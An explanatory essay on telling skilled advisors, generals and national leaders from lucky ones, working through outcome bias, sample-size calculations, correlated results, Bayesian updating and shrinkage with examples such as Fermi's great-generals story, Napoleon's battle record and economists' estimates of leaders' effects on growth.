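# Telling skilled advisors from lucky ones when decisions are few

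## What separates skill from luck, and how many results it takes

Judging advisors by their track records, meaning their past decisions or forecasts with known results, is partly a statistical problem. Fund managers and surgeons often have hundreds of results to examine, but advisors on war, diplomacy or economic policy usually have only a handful, and each result depended heavily on things the advisor didn't control.

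Suppose a head of government has two advisors, and the results of five recommendations from each are known. Four of Advisor A's recommendations succeeded, compared with two of Advisor B's. The leader wants to know whether A is the better advisor. Two people who decided by tossing a fair coin would finish at least two successes apart about one time in three, so the gap alone is weak evidence that A is better.

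Skill here means the part of an advisor's expected results that is due to the advisor and would persist over many similar decisions. Luck, or noise, is the part of a result that skill does not explain and that would change if the leader could replay the decision. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) define the two in nearly the same way, with skill as a person's stable attributes and luck as randomness independent of them. They measure the mix by the share of variation in success that would remain among people of equal skill. That share is almost zero in a "skill world" and almost 100% in a "luck world." Following the investment writer Michael Mauboussin, they put tennis near the skill end, roulette at the luck end, and business and investing in between.

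For the leader, causes the advisor could not have known count as luck, even if luck is only a name for causes nobody measured. A reader raises that objection in a comment on *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, arguing that even a coin toss follows from the force of the throw.

### One decision, one result

A good decision can turn out badly. The decision analyst Ward Edwards called a decision "a bet", and its quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions separately from their outcomes. They described a man with heart pain whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Some descriptions ended with a success and others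 with the man's death. The 20 students who read them knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the ending should have made no difference to their ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

Twenty students is a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the few participants who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, made the successful operation the riskier one, with a death rate of 8%, against 2% for the one that failed. Respondents still rated the riskier decision higher,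 at 1.66 against 0.88. The effect also appears outside questionnaires. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared football shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar places that hit the post and stayed out. The scorers received better evaluations, although the difference between the outcomes was close to pure chance.

Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), Otto thinks it does the most damage when a bad decision happens to work, because people then learn to repeat it.

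Results are still useful evidence, Baron and Hershey explain, because a leader often doesn't know what an advisor knew or how carefully the advisor weighed it, whereas the students in their study knew the odds that the physician faced. When the leader doesn't know these things, a bad result raises the probability that the reasoning was bad. Psychologists have argued over how far this justifies judging decisions by their outcomes; Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, held that one can study the practice without first settling whether it is a bias. The alternative is to score the reasoning directly, but *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, including those of AI models, points out that a key of correct choices is often impractical to assemble. It also warns that outcomes are a defensible substitute only under strong assumptions,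 for instance that the decision maker had good incentives and enough information to learn the true odds.

For most strategic advice the leader is left with results. Each one carries a little information, and the question becomes how many it takes.

### Counting independent decisions

In the simplest case, every decision either succeeds or fails, the decisions are independent, and an advisor without skill succeeds half the time. The 50% baseline is an assumption. For some kinds of decision the right baseline would be 20% or 90%, and finding it is a problem in itself.

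The leader treats an advisor as skilled only if the record is so good that a 50% advisor would match or beat it less than 5% of the time. This rule keeps the chance of crediting skill to a merely lucky advisor, which statisticians call a type I error, below 5%. The leader may also pass over an advisor who really is skilled, which is a type II error. Power is the chance of avoiding a type II error when there is a difference in skill of a given size. A common target is 80%.

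Write p₀ for the baseline success rate and p₁ for the skilled advisor's true rate. The number of decisions needed is approximately

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The two constants come from the normal curve, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. *Statistical primer* (2018), a guide to sample-size calculations, lists both. The top of the fraction measures how much luck can change a record, and the bottom is the edge the leader hopes to find. For a 60% advisor, the top is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing by the edge of 0.1 and squaring gives 152.5, so the leader needs 153 decisions.

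| Advisor's true success rate | Decisions needed for 80% power | Decisions needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 853 |
| 60% | 153 | 211 |
| 65% | 67 | 92 |
| 70% | 37 | 50 |

The formula divides by the square of the edge, so halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of results needed. The formula's numbers are approximate and a little too low. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (2021), a paper on small medical trials, tabulates the same kind of test with a correction for successes coming in whole numbers. It gives 42 cases to tell a 60% rate from a 40% one, compared with 38 from the uncorrected formula.

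With 37 decisions, the bar is 24 successes. With five, only a perfect record clears it, because a coin-tosser gets four or more right 19% of the time. Advisor A therefore fails, but so would most good advisors, because someone with a true success rate of 70% gets all five right only 17% of the time. If the leader lowered the bar to four out of five, about 53% of the 70% advisors would pass, along with nearly one coin-tosser in five, so no bar keeps both errors small with only five results.

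The leader wants to know whether A is better than B, which is harder still to establish because luck affects both records. If the two advisors worked on separate decisions, telling one who succeeds 70% of the time from one who succeeds 50% of the time takes about 74 results from each. Even if A's true success rate were 80% and B's 40%, as in their records, confirming that large difference would take about 18 results from each.

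### Results that move together

Strategic decisions are rarely independent. An advisor who misreads a rival government will probably misread it on sanctions, on arms sales and in negotiations. A world recession can cause three sound economic policies to fail at once.

Let r be the average correlation between the luck in one result and the luck in another, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always move together. When results are independent, the noise in an average of n of them has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. Correlation adds a term for every pair, and the variance becomes (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent results that would carry as much information, is therefore

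n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty decisions with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 20/2.9, or about seven, independent ones. As n grows, the expression approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of decisions counts as more than ten. A 70% advisor needs 37 independent results. Even with r as low as 0.02, the leader must collect 140 decisions to get the equivalent of that many. Above about r = 0.027, no record is long enough.

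Medical statisticians have long dealt with results that aren't independent, because patients at the same clinic resemble one another. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* (2021) gives an example in which the correlation between patients at the same clinic is only 0.01. With 10 patients per clinic, the variance of the estimate is only 9% higher than it would be if the patients were independent. With 1,000 per clinic, it is about 11 times as high, so 1,000 patients provide roughly as much information as 91 independent ones.

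The same arithmetic applies to opinions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Nine human advisors with the same training and briefings may also share errors, so a leader may learn much less from their agreement than from nine independent opinions.

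Shared shocks do less harm in a comparison of two advisors who faced the same events. Each result can be modelled as skill, plus a shock common to both advisors, plus private luck. The common shock cancels when B's result is subtracted from A's. If the luck in each result, shared and private together, has variance σ², and the luck in the two advisors' results on the same event has correlation c, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − c), compared with 2σ² for unrelated events. At c = 0.5, the comparison needs half as many events. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment tasks, uses this approach by giving each agent the same episodes with and without a package of written procedures. Comparing the paired scores accounts for differences in difficulty between episodes.

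The trick works only when the same shock moves both advisors' results in the same direction. Advisors who served ten years apart share hardly any shocks. If A recommended buying oil and B recommended selling it, a jump in the price widens the gap between them, and c is negative. Cancellation also helps only with the comparison, because two advisors who both look good in a boom may both be poor. Finally, the leader has to observe both results. Two forecasts of the same election can both be scored, but when A advises an invasion and B advises a blockade, the government does only one of them, and nobody learns how the other would have gone.

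### Results that arrive late

Even a long list of decisions is of no use until they resolve, meaning their results are clear enough to score. Suppose an advisor makes three large decisions a year for a four-year term, and each takes five years to resolve. When the term ends, none of the twelve decisions has resolved. The first results come in during the sixth year, under the next government. All twelve are in nine years after the advisor started, and at r = 0.1 they provide less information than six independent decisions would.

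An advisor who stayed in office indefinitely would accumulate three resolved decisions a year after the first five years. Reaching 37 decisions would take a little over 17 years. The 153 needed to recognise a 60% advisor would take 56 years, and the 617 needed for a 55% advisor would take more than two centuries.

A leader can get more results sooner by scoring early signs, such as whether a ceasefire survives its first six months. But these signs are not the outcomes the leader cares about. Scoring them is worthwhile only if they predict final results fairly well, and checking that requires a stock of final results.

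Skill can also change while a leader waits for results. Martin and colleagues note that it may depend on time and context. An advisor may learn, tire, or keep applying outdated lessons, and the developer of an AI advisor may replace the underlying model before the outcome of any of its decisions is known. Old results then no longer quite reflect the advisor's current skill. Dropping them leaves fewer results and more noise, while keeping them means averaging over different levels of skill. The leader would need far more data than a record of strategic decisions holds to tell which mistake is worse.

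### From a record to a belief about skill

The test above gives a yes or a no, and "not proven" doesn't much help a leader who still has to decide which advisor to rely on. Bayes' rule gives a graded answer. It combines what the leader believes about an advisor's skill before seeing the record (the prior) with the record itself to give what the leader should believe afterwards (the posterior).

Suppose there are only two types of advisor. Skilled ones succeed 70% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, and one advisor in five is skilled. The prior odds of skill are then 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a record is if the advisor is skilled than if not. Each success contributes a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each failure a factor of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

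posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Advisor A's four successes and one failure give a likelihood ratio of 1.4⁴ × 0.6, or about 2.3. This raises the odds that A is skilled from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of 37%. For Advisor B the ratio is 0.42, and the probability falls from 20% to about 10%. So A is probably an ordinary advisor who has done well, and B could still be skilled. The prior matters a good deal. If only one advisor in twenty is skilled, A's probability is 11%.

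This also shows why passing a 5% test does not make an advisor 95% certain to be skilled. Take someone who just clears the bar, with 24 successes in 37. The likelihood ratio is 4.2, and with one advisor in five skilled the posterior comes out at about 51%. Two more successes in the same 37 decisions would raise it to 85%. (Multiplying the factors like this assumes independent results; when results move together, the leader must count them at their effective number or the odds will run too far.)

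Real advisors don't come in two types. If skill varies continuously, the useful quantity is reliability, the share of the variation between advisors' records that is due to skill:

reliability = var(skill) / (var(skill) + var(noise)/n)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between records are all luck, to 1, where they are all skill. When each result is either a success or a failure, the noise variance of a single result is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5. *Reliability formula*, from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, compares hospitals this way.

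If advisors' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about two thirds of them lie between 40% and 60%, and the variance from skill is 0.01. With five results each, the variance from luck is about 0.05. Reliability is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17, which means that five sixths of the variation between records is luck.

Shrinkage means moving an estimate of skill from the raw record towards the group average, and reliability determines how far to move it. With a reliability of 0.17, the leader keeps about a sixth of each advisor's distance from the average. Advisor A's 80% becomes an estimate of 55%, and Advisor B's 40% becomes about 48%. The 40-point gap between their records becomes a gap of about 7 points in estimated skill.

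Baseball analysts derived the same correction differently. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* reproduces a rule from an analyst known as Tom Tango. Win rates across major-league teams have a standard deviation of 0.070, and chance alone over a 162-game season would produce 0.039. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves 0.058 for differences in talent. The rule adds 74 average games, 37 won and 37 lost, to any team's record, because luck and talent contribute equally to the variation at 74 games. A team with 100 wins and 62 losses becomes 137 and 99, an estimated talent of .581. A team that starts with 2 wins and 6 losses becomes 39 and 43, or .476. The number to add is the same whether the team has played 8 games or 162. For the advisors above, it is 25 average decisions, which outweigh the five real ones.

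The reliability needed depends on the use. Adams (2009), in RAND's tutorial on rating physicians, *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, cites a rule of thumb of 0.9 for conclusions about individuals and 0.7 to 0.8 for groups. Reaching 0.9 takes 225 independent decisions if the skill spread is 10 points, and 900 if it is 5 points. If decisions are correlated at r = 0.1, reliability with a 10-point spread can't exceed about 0.29, however many decisions there are.

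Adams also calculated how often unreliable ratings mislabel physicians. Suppose a rating system labels the top quarter of physicians by score as high performers. At a reliability of 0.15, close to that of a score based on five decisions, 57% of those who truly belong in the top quarter miss the label, and 19% of the others get it. At a reliability of 0.9, the figures are still 16% and 5.5%. Using a significance test instead reduces the false labels but misses more of the best physicians.

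The skill variance is the weak point of this method. In baseball it can be calculated from a full table of teams, but nobody has such a table for advisors on war and peace, though economists have tried to estimate the spread of skill among national leaders. Adams stresses that reliability depends on the group as much as on the measure, because the more alike people are, the less a given record can separate them. Advisors who reach a head of government have come through decades of selection, so they may well differ in skill by less than 10 points. The size of the noise is uncertain too. A contributor to *How much do you believe your results*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that one can often estimate it well outside a clean experiment. Pooling results from other kinds of decision or from other advisors can supply some of the missing information, as it does for surgeons.

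The leader should still use the record. If A and B are otherwise alike, A is the better choice, because A's estimate of 55% is higher than B's 48%, even though both estimates are poor. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) proves a stronger result for an organisation choosing between two people: the best selection process favours whoever did well early, even when noise is much larger than the differences in ability. Early luck therefore has a lasting effect. The leader who picks A will see how A's next decisions turn out, but may never collect the results that would have shown B to be the better advisor.

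## Generals: what a run of victories shows

Generals get clearer and faster results than most advisors do. A battle is usually over within days, and people mostly agree on who won. Even so, five victories in a row are weak evidence of skill, as a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi illustrates.

During the Second World War, the story goes, Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, how many generals deserved to be called great. Groves thought about three in every hundred did, and counted anyone who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that the opposing forces in most theatres were roughly equal, so a general had a one in two chance of winning a battle and a one in 32 chance of winning five in a row. That is also about three in a hundred, so Fermi attributed the winning runs to probability rather than genius.

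It isn't clear that this conversation ever took place. The earliest printed version anyone has firmly traced is in *Out of the Crisis*, a management book by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* reproduces the exchange from that book, which the Deming Institute dates to 1982 and others to 1986. Deming credited the story to *The Face of Battle*, by the military historian John Keegan, and the Deming Cooperative lists a 1977 edition among the works Deming cited. If the credit is right, the story was in print by 1977, but this hasn't been confirmed.

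*"Great generals" and mathematics*, an online discussion of the story's origin, reports no trace of it in the memoir by Fermi's wife or in Robert Norris's biography of Groves. It does report that the astronomer Carl Sagan told the story at a symposium in Fermi's honour and said he had heard it in Chicago, where he studied in the 1950s among physicists who had worked on the bomb. Sagan's printed version, copied in the blog post *How a scientist thinks* (2016), doesn't mention Groves. In it, unnamed officers settle on five battles and "a few percent", and Fermi ends by asking whether any of them has won ten in a row. Physicists were probably telling a story like this in the 1950s, but Groves may be a later addition, and the three in a hundred is at best a guess.

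### Five in a row

At even odds, the chance of five straight wins is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%. If a hundred ordinary generals each fight five battles, about three of them will win all five, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. The paper *Probabilità e Paradosso* (2007) notes that there would be just as many great generals if armies tossed a coin instead of fighting.

The match between Groves's figure and Fermi's is weak evidence that generals make no difference, although one contributor to the online discussion took it as strong support. Suppose that 3% of generals are great and win 80% of their battles, while the rest win 50%. Then about 4.0% of all generals would win five out of five, compared with 3.1% if none were great. Telling those two rates apart would take about 2,600 generals, by the same formula that gave 37 decisions for a 70% advisor. Counts of generals who won four,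 six and seven battles in a row would be better evidence, as the contributor said, because differences in skill would make the longest runs more common than they would be by chance.

Fermi also assumes that every general fights exactly five battles. An ordinary general who fights ten has an 11% chance of winning five in a row at some point, and one who fights twenty has a 25% chance. A general who fights only four can't qualify. So Groves's definition partly measures how often a general gets to fight.

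### From a streak to a probability of greatness

A government choosing a commander needs to know how likely a general with a streak is to be great. Bayes' rule gives this probability, which differs from the 1 in 32 chance that an ordinary general has a streak. Under the assumptions above, each victory has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so five victories multiply the odds of greatness by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. The prior odds are 3 to 97, so the posterior odds are about 0.32, a probability of 24%.

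Counting generals gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 generals, 30 are great. About 10 of the great generals and about 30 of the 970 ordinary ones win their first five battles, so about a quarter of the 40 or so unbeaten generals are great. The other 20 or so great generals have lost at least once and so fail Groves's test.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured: how common great generals are, and how often they win.

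| Share of generals who are great | Great generals win 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 3% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| 10% | 22% | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| 20% | 38% | 57% | 72% | 83% |

*Probability that a general who has won five battles out of five is great, if ordinary generals win half of theirs.*

If great generals never lost, five wins would have a likelihood ratio of 32, which would raise the probability that a general is great from 3% to just under 50%. Sagan's ten wins in a row are much better evidence. If great generals win 80% of their battles, ten straight wins have a likelihood ratio of 110 and raise the probability from 3% to 77%. But only 11% of great generals would win all ten, and a single defeat among the ten lowers the probability to 46%.

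### Who is left to judge

So far every general has fought at even odds and stayed in command whatever happened. Real armies dismiss generals who lose, and some generals die in the defeat. If each of the same 1,000 generals leaves command at the first loss, about 40 remain after five battles. Removing the losers raises the share of great generals from 3% to a quarter. But although the remaining 40 have won every battle so far, they can expect to win only about 57% of their next ones. Their records also no longer help anyone choose between them, since all 40 are unbeaten.

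This selection effect doesn't change the likelihood ratio of a survivor's record. Five wins still multiply the odds of skill by 10.5, as long as the prior is the 3% that applied to the original thousand. The mistake is to forget the 960 commanders who have dropped out and conclude from the unbeaten ones that winning must be mostly skill.

Researchers studying fighter pilots could count some of the losers as well as the winners. An ace is a pilot with at least five victories, the same number Groves used. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury combined the victory scores of First World War pilots with casualty reports to estimate how skill varied among them. They concluded that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck. Manfred von Richthofen, who had 80 victories, was probably in the top quarter of pilots for skill, but not necessarily much higher. Luck could produce such a run because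 the odds in a dogfight needn't be even. A pilot with a 95% chance of winning each fight would win 80 in a row about once in 60 attempts, compared with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ at even odds.

Each battle has a winner and a loser, so generals as a group win half the time, but a general with the larger army usually has better odds than that. Suppose all generals are equally skilled, but half command strong armies that win 70% of their battles and half command weak ones that win 30%. About 17% of the first group and 0.2% of the second will win five battles in a row. Across both groups, that averages 8.5%, nearly three times Fermi's figure, even though no general is more skilled than another.

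Strong armies also make a streak less informative. If an ordinary general would win 70% of the time with a given army and a great one 90%, the great general is only 3.5 times as likely to win five battles in a row. Five victories then raise the probability that a general is great from 3% to about 10%, compared with 24% at even odds.

Generals can also improve their odds by choosing when to fight, which is harder to classify. Judging the ground and the enemy before committing an army is surely part of a general's skill. One contributor to the online discussion cites Alexander the Great, who saw at the river Granicus that the Persian cavalry stood on poor ground and broke the usual rule against charging across a river. But some generals can wait for a good opportunity, while others must march at once to save a besieged city. Their win rates will differ even if their judgment is equally good.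 A list of battles won also leaves out the times a general got what the government wanted without a battle, which Sun Tzu considered the best kind of victory.

### Rating generals over many battles

More battles and a correction for army strength should help with some of this. Ethan Arsht tried both in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017). Arsht borrowed wins above replacement, a baseball statistic that estimates how many wins a player adds compared with a readily available substitute, but compared each general with an average one.

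The data came from Wikipedia and covered 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. Arsht recorded the commanders, the size of the forces and the result of each battle. Generals earned more points for beating a larger army than for beating a smaller one, and lost points for a defeat. At Borodino in 1812, for example, Napoleon had slightly more men than the Russians, so he earned slightly fewer points for the victory. A general's rating is the sum of his points from all his battles.

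Napoleon ranked first, with 16.679 wins above replacement, and Julius Caesar second, with 7.445. Big Board Gaming's *Best General?*, which reproduces the results, lists 43 battles for Napoleon, 38 won and 5 lost. He overcame difficult odds in 17 of the victories and was at a disadvantage in all five defeats. Robert E. Lee had the next most battles, with 27. Most generals had very few. Even if every battle had two commanders on each side, the average would be only about two battles per general, so nearly everyone in the ranking has too few battles to judge by.

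The correction for army size seems to have made little difference to Napoleon's total. If every battle were an even bet, each win would add half a point and each loss would subtract half a point, so 38 wins and 5 losses would total 16.5. Arsht's model gave 16.679. Either the adjustments were small or they nearly cancelled out. They also accounted only for army size, and a smaller army can still be stronger if it has better training, supplies or weapons.

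A more basic objection comes from *math showing Napoleon was the best general*, a discussion on a forum for strategy gamers. Because the rating is a sum, a slightly above-average general who fights often will outrank a brilliant one who fights once. One contributor argues that extra battles should narrow the error bars, which are "admittedly massive", rather than raise the score. A general who won 60 of 100 even battles would get 10 points and finish ahead of Caesar, while one who won five out of five would get 2.5.

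If the true win rates of generals vary as much as those of the advisors in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, shrinkage adds 25 battles at the average win rate to each record. The general with 60 wins in 100 battles and the one with five wins in five then both have an estimated win rate of 58%. Napoleon's falls from a raw 88% to 74%. He still looks exceptional, but his lead over everyone else would be much smaller in a ranking by estimated rate.

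Later academic work hasn't necessarily improved on this. *Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Sparse Historical Data* (2025) rates Napoleon at 9.53 out of 10, Hannibal at 8.5 and Scipio, who beat Hannibal at Zama, at 8.33. The ratings are weighted averages of scores for traits, and Hannibal's strengths include "Tactical Genius". Anyone who scores a famous commander's genius already knows which battles the commander won, so the ratings can't be independent evidence that skill won them. The paper also gives the winners of Cannae and Zama chances of 57.3% and 57.8%. It counts both as correct predictions, but random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

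### What 43 battles can establish

Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles, a record long enough to rule out plain luck. An average general fighting 43 independent battles at even odds would win 38 or more about once in eight million careers, so luck is an unlikely explanation even though Napoleon was singled out as the best of several thousand generals. The record also gives a fairly precise estimate of his win rate, between about 76% and 95%.

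A historian can't tell from Napoleon's win rate how much of it was due to him. If an average general with the same troops, officers and opponents would have won 70% of those battles, a record this good would turn up in about one in 240 careers. At 80%, it would turn up in about one in nine. A historian can't work out which baseline is right by counting victories. The battles also weren't independent, because Napoleon fought many of them with the same army or against the same enemies. If the average correlation between outcomes was only 0.1, his 43 battles provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

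Winning battles may also be the wrong thing to measure. Arsht's ranking counts Borodino as a success, and Napoleon went on to take Moscow, but the campaign destroyed most of his army. A ranking by campaigns or wars would better reflect what governments want from a general, but even Napoleon would have only a handful of results. Separating the general's contribution from the army's would take different evidence, such as the same troops fighting under several commanders, or one commander leading several very different armies.

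## National leaders: reading skill from economic growth

One leader's contribution is easier to isolate in countries than in armies, because most countries have had several leaders since the Second World War, with much the same people and institutions under each, and have new growth figures every year. Unlike advisors, national leaders make the decisions themselves, but their results also depend on both skill and luck, and economists have enough data to estimate how much leaders differ.

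Simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because leaders are more likely to lose office when the economy is doing badly. Slow growth may be why a leader left rather than something the leader caused. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, for example from a heart attack or in a plane crash. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so each one is a small natural experiment in changing the leader.

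### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since economic trouble might have prompted the killings. Of the remaining deaths, all from illness or accident, 57 had usable growth data. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

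Growth changed sharply after some leaders died. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. China's grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. But yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so by luck alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The useful question was whether growth changed more around leaders' deaths than it would by luck.

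Let σ² be the variance of yearly luck and θ the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth. If successors resemble the dead leaders no more than anyone else does, the change in growth has a variance of 2σ²/5 from luck plus 2θ² from the change of leader. Dividing the total by the part due to luck gives

J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

If leaders made no difference, J would be 1. Jones and Olken found 1.312, which makes θ about 1.5 points when σ is 6 points. A country that replaces an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better can expect to grow about 1.5 points faster each year. After ten years, its economy would be 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true spread between leaders is wider than this estimate.

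The result held up under several checks. Growth did not predict when leaders would die. When Jones and Olken moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, they found no unusual changes in growth. The effect was stronger among autocrats, at 2.1 points, and they detected no effect in democracies.

A leader's sudden death may disrupt a country no matter who takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, simulated equally able leaders whose arrival temporarily lowered growth. In these simulations, a simplified version of the Jones and Olken test, which compared each year with the one before, often found leader effects that weren't there. The original test is less prone to this error because it leaves out the year of the death, and its results remained generally strong when Jones and Olken skipped one or two more years.

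### Splitting growth into leader, country and luck

The 57 deaths show that leaders differ, but a voter or a foreign government usually wants to know about one leader. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the effect of every national leader since 1950. They adapted a method for rating schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, treating the leader as the teacher and each year's growth as a noisy test score.

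They first subtract the average growth of the country's region in that year, so that a Latin American leader doesn't take the blame for a Latin American debt crisis. What remains has three parts:

growth relative to the region = leader effect + country effect + yearly noise

The leader effect lasts for a leader's whole time in office. The country effect covers whatever keeps a country's growth above or below its region's under every leader, such as its institutions or geography. Yearly noise is everything else, including harvests, wars the leader did not start and errors in the statistics. The simulations use standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders, 1 for countries and 5 for noise, close to the estimates from real data (1.33, 0.65 and 4.58).

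Each of the 500 simulations kept the real dates of each leader's term but used invented growth figures, with the leader, country and noise effects drawn at random. Because the true effect of every simulated leader was known, each estimation method's error could be measured.

| Method | Typical error (points of growth a year) |
|---|---|
| Average growth during the leader's term | 3.22 |
| Assuming all leaders are equal | 1.50 |
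| Best estimate, using subtraction and shrinkage | 1.28 |

*Root mean squared errors from the simulations by Easterly and Pennings.*

Judging leaders by their average growth rate, the figure newspapers and obituaries usually quote, produced more than twice the error of assuming that every leader is average. With these values, a leader has to stay in office for more than 20 years before the average growth rate becomes the better guide. Even the best method reduces the error by only about 15% compared with assuming that every leader is average.

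### One leader worked by hand

Suppose a leader governs for six years, during which the country grows 3 points a year faster than its region. Leaving country effects aside for the moment, the reliability of the record is

1.5² / (1.5² + 5²/6) = 2.25 / (2.25 + 4.17) = 0.35

The leader's estimated effect is 35% of the 3 points, or 1.05 points a year. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.35), or 1.21 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 3.4. The leader has about an 81% chance of being better than average, but could easily be worse. For the whole interval to be above zero, the country would have to outgrow its region by about 6.8 points a year for six years. Only about one six-year leader in 130 would have a record that far from average in either direction.

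Now suppose the growth record covers 50 years, and in the other 44 the country also outgrew its region, by an average of 1 point. Part of this leader's 3 points probably belongs to the country. But the 1 point isn't a clean measure of the country effect, because it also contains luck and the skill of the other leaders. If they served six years each, there were about 7.3 of them, and the share of the 1 point to subtract is

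1² / (1² + 5²/44 + 1.5²/7.3) = 1 / (1 + 0.57 + 0.31) = 0.53

That leaves 2.47 points. The rest of the country effect is still uncertain and counts as extra noise, so the shrinkage factor becomes

2.25 / (2.25 + 1 × (1 − 0.53) + 4.17) = 0.33

The final estimate of skill is 0.33 × 2.47, or about 0.8 points a year. That is less than a third of the leader's record of 3 points a year for six years, which would make most leaders' reputations.

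Easterly and Pennings did the same for real leaders, with a separate noise level for each country. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, ranked first. Botswana's income per person grew by 9.56% a year under him. Adjusting for the region and for other Botswanan leaders left about 7.6 points. Multiplying that by his shrinkage factor of 0.43 gives 3.25 points, with an interval from about 1.3 to 5.2.

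### Why staying longer doesn't settle it

If there were no country effects, a leader would need about 44 years in office for a reliability of 0.8, and 100 years for 0.9. A few leaders have ruled for decades, but the longer one person governs, the fewer years the country spends under anyone else, and the harder it is to separate the leader's effect on growth from the country's. Paul Biya of Cameroon and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe were each in office for around two thirds of the years in their country's growth record, so subtracting the country's average growth would also subtract about two thirds of whatever they contributed.

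The formulas above show that a long time in office helps little in telling a leader's skill from luck. The table below assumes a 50-year record in which all the other leaders serve six years each.

| Years in office | Reliability, no country effects | Reliability, with country effects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

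After about 25 years, extra time in office adds almost nothing to how reliably a leader's skill can be judged from economic growth. A leader who rules for the whole record is slightly harder to judge than one who rules for 40 years, because the data include no predecessor or successor for comparison. Reliability for such a leader could not exceed 0.69, however long they ruled.

The yearly results may also be less independent than the formulas assume, because booms and slumps often last several years. If the average correlation between the luck in different years of a six-year term were only 0.1, the six years would give as much information as four independent years, and the reliability without country effects would fall from 0.35 to 0.26.

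### The leaders who stand out

In the 2020 paper, Easterly and Pennings studied 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data. They could distinguish 44 from average, 26 as better for growth and 18 as worse. For the other 93%, the interval for the leader's effect on growth included zero. The intervals already account for how much leaders vary, so if the model is right, each of the 44 has less than a 2.5% chance of actually being on the other side of average.

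The intervals depend on leaders' effects following a normal curve. The final version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), uses robust intervals instead, which are designed to remain valid when the effects follow some other distribution. Easterly and Pennings still found that relatively few leaders stood out and that many of those were surprises.

In the 2020 paper's list, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore is on the good side and Idi Amin of Uganda is on the bad side. But Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are also on the bad side, partly because Europe, which is in the same region as the United States in this analysis, was growing quickly at the time. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, ranks only 186th, and his interval includes zero. China's growth was very noisy, and it was also high under most of its other leaders. Only 15 of the 44 leaders on the list would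 be among the 25 best and 25 worst by raw growth.

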